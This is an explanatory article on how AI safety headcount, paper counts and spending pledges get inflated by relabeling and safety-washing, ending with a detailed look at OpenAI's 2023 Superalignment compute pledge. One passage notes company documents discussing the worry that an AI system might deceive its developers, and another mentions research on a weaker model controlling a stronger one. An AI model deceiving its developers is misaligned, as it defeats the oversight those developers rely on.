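# Relabeling and safety-washing in AI safety headcount and spending figures

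## How existing work comes to be counted as AI safety

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Estimates of its size measure either headcount or spending. Headcounts are usually given in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half time count as one. Some figures are self-reported, meaning that the organisation they describe supplied them and no outsider has checked them. Others are bottom-up counts, in which an analyst lists organisations or teams and adds up their staff or budgets. One such count in 2025 gave a total of about 1,100 FTE worldwide. Bottom-up counts often rely on self-reported numbers too, because analysts tend to start with an organisation's own website when they estimate the size of a team.

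Any of these totals can rise through relabeling, which means calling existing work "safety" without changing what people do. For example, a company, university lab or ministry that already pays people to work on product reliability, security or ethics can start describing them as safety staff. Safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that an organisation gives safety high priority. Relabeling is one way to do that, but organisations also relabel for administrative reasons, such as a reorganisation or a budget form with only one suitable category.

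### What the figures are for

Headcount and spending figures are most often used to judge how neglected a problem is, meaning how little work it gets for its size. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, partly bases its case on a headcount. It puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand", far fewer than work on climate change, and gives this as a reason for readers to join them. The organisation's earlier *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) used an estimate for the same purpose, raising it from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents under the heading "Neglectedness estimate".

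Those two numbers use different definitions, so the several-fold increase between them may overstate the field's growth. Hilton counted people who work directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent), and "the most important challenges from AI" is a looser phrase. Some of the growth is surely real, but nobody can work out from the two numbers alone how much of the increase comes from the looser phrase, and the increase doesn't imply that anyone misled anybody.

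Headcounts also affect grant decisions, sometimes mechanically. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *is ai safety still neglected*, one commenter argues that if AI safety is ten times as large a problem as biorisk (the danger from pathogens), and returns are logarithmic, then it should get ten times the resources. Suppose resources *x* put into a problem of size *w* produce value *w* log *x*. The next unit of resources then produces *w*/*x*, and a funder who wants the most value will equalize *w*/*x* across problems, which makes *x* proportional to *w*.

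If the reported *x* is twice the true one, the funder computes half the real value for the next dollar and stops giving when the amount of existing work is half what she was aiming for. If *x* is undercounted by half, she errs by the same factor in the other direction. Nobody knows whether returns to safety research are logarithmic, but under any rule with diminishing returns, an overcount makes further funding look less valuable than it is, and an undercount makes it look more valuable. The inputs are also uncertain. Another passage in the thread puts the field at fewer than 50 people doing promising work on existential safety and fewer than 200 thinking about AI safety full-time, a fourfold gap that depends on who is counted.

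Employees, customers and regulators look at staff and spending to judge whether a company is keeping its safety promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had then secured. An inflated figure gives the company credit for work it has not done and reduces its incentive to do it. It can also draw people who care about AI safety into jobs that have little to do with it.

### The term and its model, greenwashing

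Adam Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed. He modeled it on greenwashing, the practice of presenting a company or product as better for the environment than it is. His example of greenwashing is the oil company Chevron, which spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California but many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected something similar in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because more people would gain from making their projects look alignment-friendly as the field attracted more money and attention. He thought this had already begun, and pointed to a start-up that was training models to operate other software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He acknowledged that his evidence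 about the start-up was thin, since he had read its website but spoken to no one who worked there.

Lizka Vaintrob's *Beware safety-washing*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 January 2023, describes one form of safety-washing in which a company sets up a safety team, shows it off to journalists and gives it little power. The FTE figure for such a team may be exact and still leave a false impression, so safety-washing can happen without inflated numbers. Relabeling can also happen without any intention to mislead.

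The word may be older than either post. A commenter under Scholl's post recalled hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. It has since gained meanings that don't concern staff or money. Researchers now apply it to safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track general capability, and *Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses it to mean that current tests systematically overestimate a language model's safety. The ICML paper's sense does not require intent to mislead.

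Safety-washing is only partly comparable to greenwashing. Scholl guesses that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels do slightly more good than harm, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. The same can be true of a relabeled team, which may do useful work under its new name as it did under its old one. But AI safety is harder to measure than pollution. An outsider can measure a factory's emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, while researchers do not agree on a unit of AI safety. People who want to compare organisations therefore rely on staff and budget figures, which relabeling can inflate.

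### Six ways a total grows without new work

A pledge is a promise of future resources, and an outlay is what an organisation has used or paid. The examples are invented.

1. Renaming a team: a company's 40 spam and abuse moderators become "AI Safety Operations" on Monday and moderate the same queue on Tuesday.
2. Widening the definition: last year's report counted 30 alignment researchers, and this year's adds 80 privacy lawyers and reliability engineers who already worked there.
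3. Counting part-time staff as whole people: twelve engineers each give one day a week to safety tests, and the company reports twelve safety staff where it has 2.4 FTE.
4. Counting one person or grant twice: a foundation gives $5 million to an intermediary, which passes it to a lab, and a survey of funders adds up $10 million.
5. Announcing the same money again: a minister unveils $50 million in the spring budget and the same $50 million at an autumn summit, and newspapers write of $100 million.
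6. Counting a pledge as an outlay: a company promises $100 million over five years and pays $8 million in the first, and a table of that year's spending shows $100 million.

Existing work can come to be counted as AI safety when a team is renamed to fit an unchanged definition, or when the definition is widened to cover teams that have kept their names. The final figure doesn't show which of these happened. Someone checking it can detect renaming from an old organisation chart, but can detect widening only from an old copy of the definition.

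These errors also add up. A company might have 20 full-time researchers on catastrophic risk. Under a wider definition of safety, it adds 40 content moderators, for a total of 60. It then adds 30 product engineers who each spend a fifth of their time testing for dangerous capabilities, and counts them as 30 people rather than 6 FTE, which brings the total to 90. Ten of the researchers are also on the security department's list and are counted twice, which makes 100. The company can now announce 100 safety staff, although only 26 FTE do the work that a reader worried about catastrophe has in mind. The company could defend most of these steps. If it keeps the new method, only the first year's jump is artificial. Later growth rates may be accurate, but the base is still nearly four times too high for that reader.

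### How companies use the word in public

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the word in their public documents. The researchers searched each company's website for seven keywords (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and took the top 25 results from each site. The resulting 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 updates such as posts on policy changes, 28 opinion or perspective pieces, and 9 help or research pages. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text makes a particular arrangement of power seem natural. Two of them drew up a list of codes, tested it separately on random documents and revised it, and one then coded the whole set.

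De and colleagues found that the companies discuss a wide range of topics. These include a promise not to train models on business customers' data by default, usage rules, compliance with European privacy law and American health-privacy law, reports on banned accounts, and board committees. They also include tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the worry that a system might deceive its developers. De and colleagues group the topics under responsibility, governance and risk. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments, and leave it vague who is responsible for harm that has already happened. They favour outside rules as long as the rules are light, and describe risk management as a continuous cycle of testing, limiting and revising.

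That last idea complicates a headcount the most, because if safety is a continuous process that runs through the whole organisation, no clear line separates safety staff from other staff. According to one document in the study, OpenAI spent more than six months "working across the organization" to make GPT-4 safer and more aligned before its release. Two honest accountants could differ widely on which of those people count as safety staff, and for what share of the six months.

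De and colleagues hold a broad view of safety, so they included documents on trust, transparency and accountability even if the word "safety" didn't appear in them. Some of the breadth they found therefore came from their search terms. They also read only public texts from three companies, and had no staff lists or budgets to compare them with. Their work is decent evidence that these companies speak of safety loosely, but it doesn't show whether any of them has padded a headcount.

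*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counts words in 454 OpenAI documents from December 2015 to July 2025. In the 424 web articles among them, "safe" and related words appear 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" never appears more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so part of the rise may only mean that OpenAI published more, but it is harder to explain that way why safety words outnumber "ethics" by about a hundred to one. The paper also examines the website's own tags. Of 52 research articles tagged "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the body. A 2023 post, "Planning for AGI and beyond", was first tagged "Safety & Alignment" and later just "Safety". Anyone who measured OpenAI's safety output by counting tags would have got a different total after that change.

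### Fair labels and misleading totals

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) give a less suspicious explanation for the broad use of "safety" than companies stretching the word. They draw on the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual widening of words for harm such as "bullying" or "trauma". In safety engineering, where they start, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In AI, "safety" has since spread to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as damage to a user's emotional wellbeing. They attribute much of this to the technology, because chatbots and recommendation systems can affect people in ways that a signalling system could not.

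Relative to the engineering definition of safety, extinction risk is as recent an addition as algorithmic bias, so people who count only work on preventing catastrophe as AI safety cannot claim to be using the original sense. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening of the term is good on balance. It helps people see more of the ways a system can do damage, and it may lead them to specify which harm they mean. It also gives the word too many meanings, and because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding, they regard the widening as partly a tool for competing for resources.

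Readers of the early posts on safety-washing objected that the accusation can be used to attack anyone with a different research agenda. A researcher may think that AI could do great harm through misuse, biased decisions or faulty medical diagnosis, but find the arguments about extinction weak. If she has her team work on the dangers of systems already in use, she is making AI safer, and accusing her of safety-washing punishes her for disagreeing about which risks matter.

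The objection seems right about the label, but the total can still mislead. Suppose a government lab reports 300 safety staff, of whom 250 work on bias and offensive output and 50 on loss of control over advanced systems. All 300 may deserve the label. However, a reader who sees only the total and wants to know how many people are working to keep control of advanced AI would overestimate by a factor of six. The remedy is to break the number down by the harm each group works against, which doesn't require judging anyone's sincerity.

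Core safety work, the part most relevant to readers concerned about catastrophe, is work whose main purpose is to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, under a definition stated before counting. Much of the rest is dual-purpose work, which serves safety and also a product, reliability, security or compliance need. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a pathogen protects both the public and the company's reputation. Strict counts tend to exclude such work and so understate the amount of safety work, while relabeling overstates it. Work is additional if nobody would have done it, or paid for it, without the safety programme that claims it. Dual-purpose work can be real safety work without being additional, as when the company would have built the filter anyway.

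### Deceit, honest breadth and redirection

A safety figure can jump without a jump in payroll for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different discount weight. The discount weight is the share, from 0 to 1, of a claimed person or dollar that an analyst accepts as safety work.

An organisation is being deceitful if it reports a broad total because it knows that its audience understands "AI safety" narrowly. The total alone can't establish that motive, so one needs evidence of what people inside knew, such as an internal definition that differs from the public one. Outsiders seldom have such evidence. Staff may also talk themselves into the description that suits their employer, and then it may be impossible to tell, even from inside, whether anyone lied. Where there is evidence of deceit, the relabeled staff get a weight near 0, and the organisation's other figures deserve closer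 scrutiny.

The government lab's figure of 300 would be an honest use of a broad definition if the lab published that definition and kept to it from year to year. How many of the 300 to count would then depend on what the reader wants to estimate. An estimate of work on loss of control would exclude the 250 people who work on bias and offensive output, while an estimate of work on present harms would include all of them.

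Sceptics are most likely to misjudge redirection, in which existing staff move to new safety work. Suppose that 20 security engineers who used to protect customer accounts switch, at the start of March, to preventing the theft of the company's most capable models, and their team gets a new name with "safety" in it. Their work is new, and it is also additional if the safety programme caused the move. From outside, though, the change looks exactly like relabeling, because the safety figure rises suddenly without any new hires. If the definition of safety includes protecting advanced models, the engineers should have a weight of about 0 for January and February and about 1 from March on, or nearly 17 FTE for the calendar year. An analyst who excludes every renamed team would miss all of them. An analyst can distinguish redirection from relabeling by checking what the team stopped doing. After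 a real redirection, either someone else protects the customer accounts or nobody does, and both leave evidence that a new name alone would not.

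## Fix the definition and the unit before counting

A company that announces "hundreds of people work on safety here" could defend the claim almost regardless of what those people do. To check it, an outsider needs to know who counts, what they do, how much of their time they spend on safety, the date of the count, and the total they are part of. Critics can be just as vague. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and referred to a rough estimate of "safety-oriented roles". How alarming that is depends on whether those roles include content moderators and privacy lawyers or only alignment researchers.

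### A claim that an outsider can check

Suppose a company with 2,000 full-time employees says that "hundreds" of them work on safety, meaning 370 people in five groups. The company defines core safety work as alignment research, interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), testing for dangerous capabilities, and protecting its most capable models from theft. Managers then estimate what share of its time each group spends on that work.

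| Group | People | Share of time on core safety work | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 60 | all | 60 |
| Researchers who test models | 45 | half | 22.5 |
| Security engineers | 80 | a quarter | 20 |
| Content moderators | 150 | none | 0 |
| Privacy and compliance lawyers | 35 | none | 0 |
| Total | 370 | | 102.5 |

The company can now make a claim an outsider could check: "On 30 June 2026, people on our payroll spent the equivalent of about 100 full-time jobs on alignment and interpretability research, dangerous-capability tests and the protection of our models, out of 2,000 in the company." That is about 5% of its staff time. The figure is rounded from 102.5, which would imply too much precision because the half and the quarter used to calculate it are managers' guesses.

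A reader who cares about present harms may want to count the moderators as safety staff, which gives 252.5 FTE, or 12.6% of the company. But if an outside firm employs the moderators, a company that counts them as safety staff must also add them to its total headcount. The share is then 252.5 out of 2,150, or 11.7%.

The choice of total matters even more. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 employees are research staff. The company could truthfully say that 21% of its research time goes into core safety work (82.5 FTE out of 400, after dropping the security engineers, who are not research staff). Both 5% and 21% are correct for the same company on the same day, so its press office can choose the one that sounds better.

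A headcount figure needs a date because forty full-time researchers who join on 1 December count as 40 FTE at year-end but a little over 3 FTE when averaged over the year.

### A count built from named organisations

Few organisations publish anything as specific as that sentence, so outsiders have to estimate the total for the whole field. The 2025 count of about 1,100 FTE is the one people most often have in mind. It includes about 600 FTE in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

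The analyst found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites, and entered each one in a spreadsheet with its founding year and an FTE figure. To estimate FTE, the analyst looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and its research, then made what they called an intuitive guess. The technical list includes the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTE), Anthropic (40), the testing nonprofit METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and a few researchers who work alone. The largest entries on the non-technical list are the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40).

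Readers soon found that Apart Research, a nonprofit, was on the technical list twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. Several thought the figures for company teams were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. The analyst had relied on published research agendas and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, but conceded that including staff who do some safety work alongside other work could raise the total considerably. There were also errors in the other direction. The list had 25 FTE at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of that was relevant to advanced AI.

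Corrections of this kind mostly cancel out, and the two published versions of the count total 1,109 and 1,104 FTE. The increase in the figures for past years is more worrying. The estimate of technical researchers in 2016 rose from fewer than 50 in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version. One reader inferred that the analyst keeps discovering people who had been working on safety for years, and that the true technical figure is therefore still 50 to 100% higher, at 900 to 1,200.

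That inference is probably too strong. The analyst had added organisations, but had also changed how the spreadsheet handles past years. The old model started each organisation at one person and let it grow steadily, while the new one gives every organisation its 2025 staff from the year it was founded. It therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, which isn't credible. The analyst also reports that technical FTE grew 21% a year, but because of the same shortcut, that rate measures only how fast organisations were founded and leaves out hiring at existing ones.

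The longer list also affects the comparison with 2022. The estimates rise from 400 FTE in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, an apparent increase by a factor of 2.75. However, organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 non-technical FTE in one version of the 2025 list, although the 2022 estimate for the entire non-technical field was 100. Such organisations also account for about 370 to 400 technical FTE, depending on which Apart Research row is right, against a 2022 estimate of 300. If none of them had hired anyone since 2022, the field would have had roughly 660 to 690 FTE that year and would have grown by a factor of only 1.6. They surely did hire, so the real factor is probably between 1.6 and 2.75. The analyst found more organisations and took a wider view of which ones belong, which alone may account for a large part of the apparent growth.

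The count of 1,100 also dates from September 2025, and some 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026 alone. A figure for the end of 2026 should be higher, but one can't simply add the graduates to the 1,100, because many of those fellowships last only a few months and not everyone stays in the field.

### What a list keeps out and what it misses

Despite its faults, a list like this is hard to inflate by relabeling. Suppose a company with 30 FTE on the list announces 300 safety staff, most of them moderators and reliability engineers. Someone who adds up companies' own totals would count all 300, raising the world total by about a quarter. The analyst who keeps the list would look for 300 people publishing safety research, fail to find them, and leave the entry at about 30. A wrong guess about a company also has a limited effect on the total. Anthropic,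 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have about 110 of the 1,100 FTE, so doubling all four entries would raise the total by about a tenth.

An organisation's label can still affect the count. An analyst is more likely to find an organisation that has "AI safety" in its name or mission statement, and once it is on the list, the count tends to include most of its staff, even those who do other work. One reader suggested calling the result "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and the analyst agreed that this is what the number measures.

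The same reader, who does technical safety research at a university, thought the omissions outweighed the overcounting. Some academics spend nearly all their time on safety without using the word or belonging to a safety organisation. Chinese research institutes and American "responsible AI" centres may be missing too, although whether the American centres belong depends on the definition. Inside companies, a list based on team pages misses anyone who does safety work from a product or infrastructure team. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted in 2024 that technology companies would argue safety is built into their work. That argument suits the companies, but it is partly true, because the list leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week making a model harder to misuse.

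Surveying the companies, as the Future of Life Institute does, can reach part-time contributors, but each company answers using whatever definition it prefers. An analyst who wants to include these contributors would do better to start from the list and add them at a discounted weight than to start from a company's total and try to work out who is in it.

### Counting papers narrowly

The definition of AI safety matters as much when counting papers as when counting people, even though papers seem like a more reliable unit because anyone can read them and nobody has to guess how many hours they took.

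Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams used a narrow definition of safety research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, their 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They counted papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on "safe AI development", meaning work on building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper on making a model forget how to build biological weapons would count, but one on making it forget a person's private data would not.

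Using the same definition doesn't guarantee the same count, and versions of the study give different totals. The summary on the institute's own page gives 61 papers in eight research approaches. The summary in *IAPS*, a LessWrong post about the study (Stein-Perlman, 2024), gives 80 papers in nine, almost a third more. Both use the same definition and cover the same companies from January 2022 to July 2024, so the difference must come from how the researchers searched for papers or decided which to include. One approach that was empty in the first version apparently gained at least one paper.

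In the comments under Stein-Perlman's post, Arthur Conmy, a Google DeepMind researcher, estimated that the dataset missed about half of his company's work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's inner workings) in that period. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had come up in neither of the study's two searches, one for title keywords and one for papers linked from company websites. He declined to add them by hand because that would have treated one company differently from the others.

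Delaney also let each company decide what counted as a paper. He included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", short reports on interpretability work, because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. Conmy thought some of Google DeepMind's blog posts were of a comparable standard, but Delaney left them out because Google DeepMind didn't call them papers. Even a strict outside count can therefore depend on what a company calls its work. Delaney's rule seems defensible because it is consistent, but it skews the comparison between companies.

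The narrow search found no company papers that were mainly about multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when AI systems interact. But Delaney and his co-authors point out that Google DeepMind has a Game Theory and Multi-Agent team, whose members don't describe their work as safety. They also note that the company has published "Melting Pot", a set of tests for cooperation between systems, which contained none of the keywords. A reader who saw only the table would conclude that nobody at these companies was working on the problem.

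### Counting papers broadly

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,178 "safety and reliability" papers among 9,439 generative AI papers, or 12.5%. The category covers identifying or reducing harm from AI and making models more reliable, both before and after release. The 9,439 papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and have at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities.

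They first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "control", "evaluation", "testing" or "trust", which left about half of the dataset. They then used an OpenAI model to check whether each remaining paper was really about safety and reliability, and discarded most of them. Stopping after the keyword search would have put safety research at about half of all generative AI research, four times the final share.

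The final category is still broad. Its alignment heading includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper on improving how a chatbot follows instructions can qualify. Much of that work is dual-purpose, and companies would do it even without a safety programme. Strauss and colleagues define the category broadly because they are worried about harm from products already on the market. They found that only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, misinformation or persuasion. Delaney and his co-authors, who started from large-scale accidents and misuse, expected multi-agent safety and two other technical areas to get too little research. Both may be right, since they were looking at different risks.

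The unit matters here too. In most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with half a paper if two of its four authors work there. This method lowers the count from 1,178 papers to 693 but raises the share slightly, to 13.6%. One of their tables lists 6,104 academic and 2,157 company papers under "All Generative AI", but those numbers leave out the safety papers, so dividing 1,178 by their sum gives 14.3%, which is too high.

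The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, covers far more research. ETO defines AI safety research as work on getting AI systems to do what they are meant to do, in real conditions, with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, but not most work on privacy, and public policy research is unlikely to qualify. Staff labeled a sample of articles by hand. The team then built a classifier from keyword rules and similar rules of thumb, keeping only the rules that were right at least 74% of the time on a test set. The classifier makes mistakes, and ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

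ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at about 2% of all AI research. ETO's current data, for 2019 to 2024, imply a share of about 3%. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and says these are 21% of the world total, which makes that total about 56,000. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles.

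### Why the shares don't compare

| Count | What counts as safety | Where the papers come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Making large-scale misuse or accidents unlikely | Three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 61 or 80 papers, no share |
| Strauss and colleagues | Reducing harm or making models more reliable | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439 (12.5%) |
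| ETO | Working as intended with few harmful side effects | All English-language AI articles, 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 of 1.85 million (3%) |

Much of the gap between 12.5% and 3% comes from measuring safety papers against different totals. Some of the difference may be real, but the figures don't show that leading companies and universities put four times as much of their effort into safety as everyone else. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI with medical uses, about a tenth of the total, and more than 130,000 on large language models, about 7%. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on language models and other generative systems, so they left out most of the medical imaging, robotics and factory automation research in ETO's total. Safety work on chatbots is naturally a bigger share of chatbot research than of all AI research.

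Also, neither definition fully contains the other. ETO calls its definition "very broad", but it mostly leaves out privacy and policy, each of which has its own category in the study by Strauss and colleagues. Adding or removing a topic therefore can't convert one figure into the other. A 2026 tracker of papers at three machine-learning conferences gives a figure of 4.2%, using yet another definition and set of papers.

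It is easier to compare like with like within one source. In ETO's data, which use the same definition and years for both countries, safety articles make up about 4.5% of American AI research and 1.5% of Chinese AI research. The data omit articles published only in Chinese, so the Chinese figure may not hold for them.

Changes in a source's methods can distort comparisons over time. ETO's share rose from 2% to 3% between two editions, but the number of articles with American authors fell from about 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829. That number should have risen, because the newer edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, a year with far more safety research. Between the editions, ETO had also improved its data on authors' affiliations and expanded its classification of research fields. These changes probably explain the drop and may account for part of the rise in the overall share.

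## Check a pledge of compute or money

When someone counts people or papers, the people and papers already exist. A pledge concerns resources that nobody has used yet, so an outsider has to follow it from announcement to delivery, often over several years. Along the way the promise tends to lose its conditions. Journalists shorten it, officials quote the short version, and the organisation that made it may start to describe it differently. Six steps guard against this:

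1. Find the exact words in the original announcement, since coverage of it may have dropped a condition.
2. Find the base. A pledge of 20% could mean 20% of a fixed amount or of one that grows every year.
3. Find the period, and check whether any part falls due before the end.
4. Find the recipient, which may be a named team, a subject of research or a whole organisation.
5. Look for evidence of delivery from people in a position to know, such as those due to receive the resources.
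6. Look for later rewording, and compare each new version with the original.

OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power needs all six.

### The words of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to find out how to get AI much smarter than people, or superintelligence, to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised that during those four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem. Compute is computing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

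OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so chips it acquired later don't enlarge the pledge. It didn't say how much compute that was, or whether "secured" included capacity ordered for later years as well as chips it could already use. Outsiders therefore couldn't convert the 20% into a number of chips. The pledge runs to July 2027, and OpenAI set no amount for any single year.

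The recipient of the compute is harder to identify. Near the top of the announcement, OpenAI introduced the team and promised the compute to "this effort", which sounds like the team. Further down, it promised the compute to the subject of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that subject, and added that "we expect many teams to contribute". OpenAI also described the team's work as "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models and on misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance. A reader could fairly infer that compute for that existing work would not count towards the 20%.

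It is less clear whether all of the 20% would be additional. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's tweet that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Those researchers must already have been using some compute. If OpenAI counted that compute towards the pledge, part of the 20% was relabeled existing compute.

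Within days of the pledge, the South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute it "has secured over the next four years". The report left out "to date", so a reader could easily take the 20% to apply to everything OpenAI would acquire until 2027.

### What 20% comes to

How much that changes the pledge depends on how fast OpenAI's supply of chips grows. Let *C* be the computing that its July 2023 chips could do in one year, and assume its compute triples every year. It uses *C* in the first year, 3*C* in the second, 9*C* in the third and 27*C* in the fourth, or 40*C* in total.

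| Reading of the pledge | Compute owed over four years | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's computing at the 2023 level, spread over four years | 0.2*C* | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, running in every year | 0.8*C* | 2% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 8*C* | 20% |

The largest reading is forty times the smallest. It contradicts the words "secured to date", but it is what most people would understand by "20% of OpenAI's compute". Even if a fifth of the 2023 chips is pledged permanently, its share of the company's compute falls from 20% in the first year to 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth.

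The team apparently didn't know which reading applied. In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team's work listed three things OpenAI might have meant: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the commitment arriving in the fourth. If the percentages refer to the 2023 base, the first comes to 0.8*C* and the other two to 0.2*C*.

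The pledge is very easy to keep on paper if OpenAI can deliver the compute late. In this model, OpenAI could give nothing for three years and then deliver the entire 0.2*C* by lending its fourth-year chips to alignment research for less than three days. Delivering 0.8*C* would take about eleven days. That might satisfy the wording of the pledge, but researchers who have until 2027 to solve a problem can't do much with chips that arrive in the last two weeks.

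The percentages depend heavily on the assumption that compute triples each year. If compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the total is *C*(1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³), and dividing 0.2*C* and 0.8*C* by that total gives the shares.

| Yearly growth | Total compute | 0.2*C* as a share | 0.8*C* as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4*C* | 5% | 20% |
| Doubling | 15*C* | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Tripling | 40*C* | 0.5% | 2% |
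| Fivefold | 156*C* | 0.13% | 0.5% |

Doubling is probably a cautious assumption, given how much computing power OpenAI has been buying. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, and cited a September 2025 agreement to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. These figures make it unlikely that the 2023 base is still a large part of what OpenAI uses. They don't give a growth rate for 2023 to 2027, because much of the money is for later years and a contract only promises future capacity. If growth is anywhere from doubling to fivefold, the pledge as written comes to between about 0.1% and 5% of the company's compute over the four years.

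### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received much less, through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. These people said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

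All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike publicly supported part of their account after resigning in May 2024, when he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The anonymous sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. A shortage that came before the vote can't have been a punishment for it, but in either version the team got far less than 20%.

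In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model successfully controlled a stronger one, though one of Kahn's sources thought the lack of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Because the team did real research, its 25 or so people belong in a count of safety staff even if the compute pledge went unfulfilled.

Two years later, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a figure for the team's share. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) covered the investigation on 6 April, and *OpenAI #16*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the passage on compute. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of it was on the oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The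 researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

Leike also told the two reporters that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI benefited from the pledge immediately, whether or not it ever delivered the chips. thezvi, a harsh critic of the company on this point, judged the article mostly fair but thought it tended to make events look suspicious.

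The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Kahn's half-dozen, so the two articles don't necessarily provide ten independent sources. The 1% to 2% is a share of OpenAI's compute, which was growing, while the pledge was a share of the compute it had in July 2023. Comparing the two percentages requires converting them to a common base.

If OpenAI's compute stayed at *C* for the team's roughly ten months, the team was getting 1% to 2% of *C* a year. If compute grew smoothly from *C* to 3*C* over a year, it averaged about 1.8*C*, and the team was getting 1.8% to 3.6% of *C* a year. The team was due 20% of *C* a year if OpenAI had promised a permanent fifth of its 2023 chips, or 5% if OpenAI was spreading 0.2*C* evenly over four years. It therefore received between a twentieth and just under a fifth of what it was due under the first reading, and between a fifth and about seven-tenths under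 the second. All of these fractions would be lower if the team's chips were old and the four people were counting chips rather than computing power.

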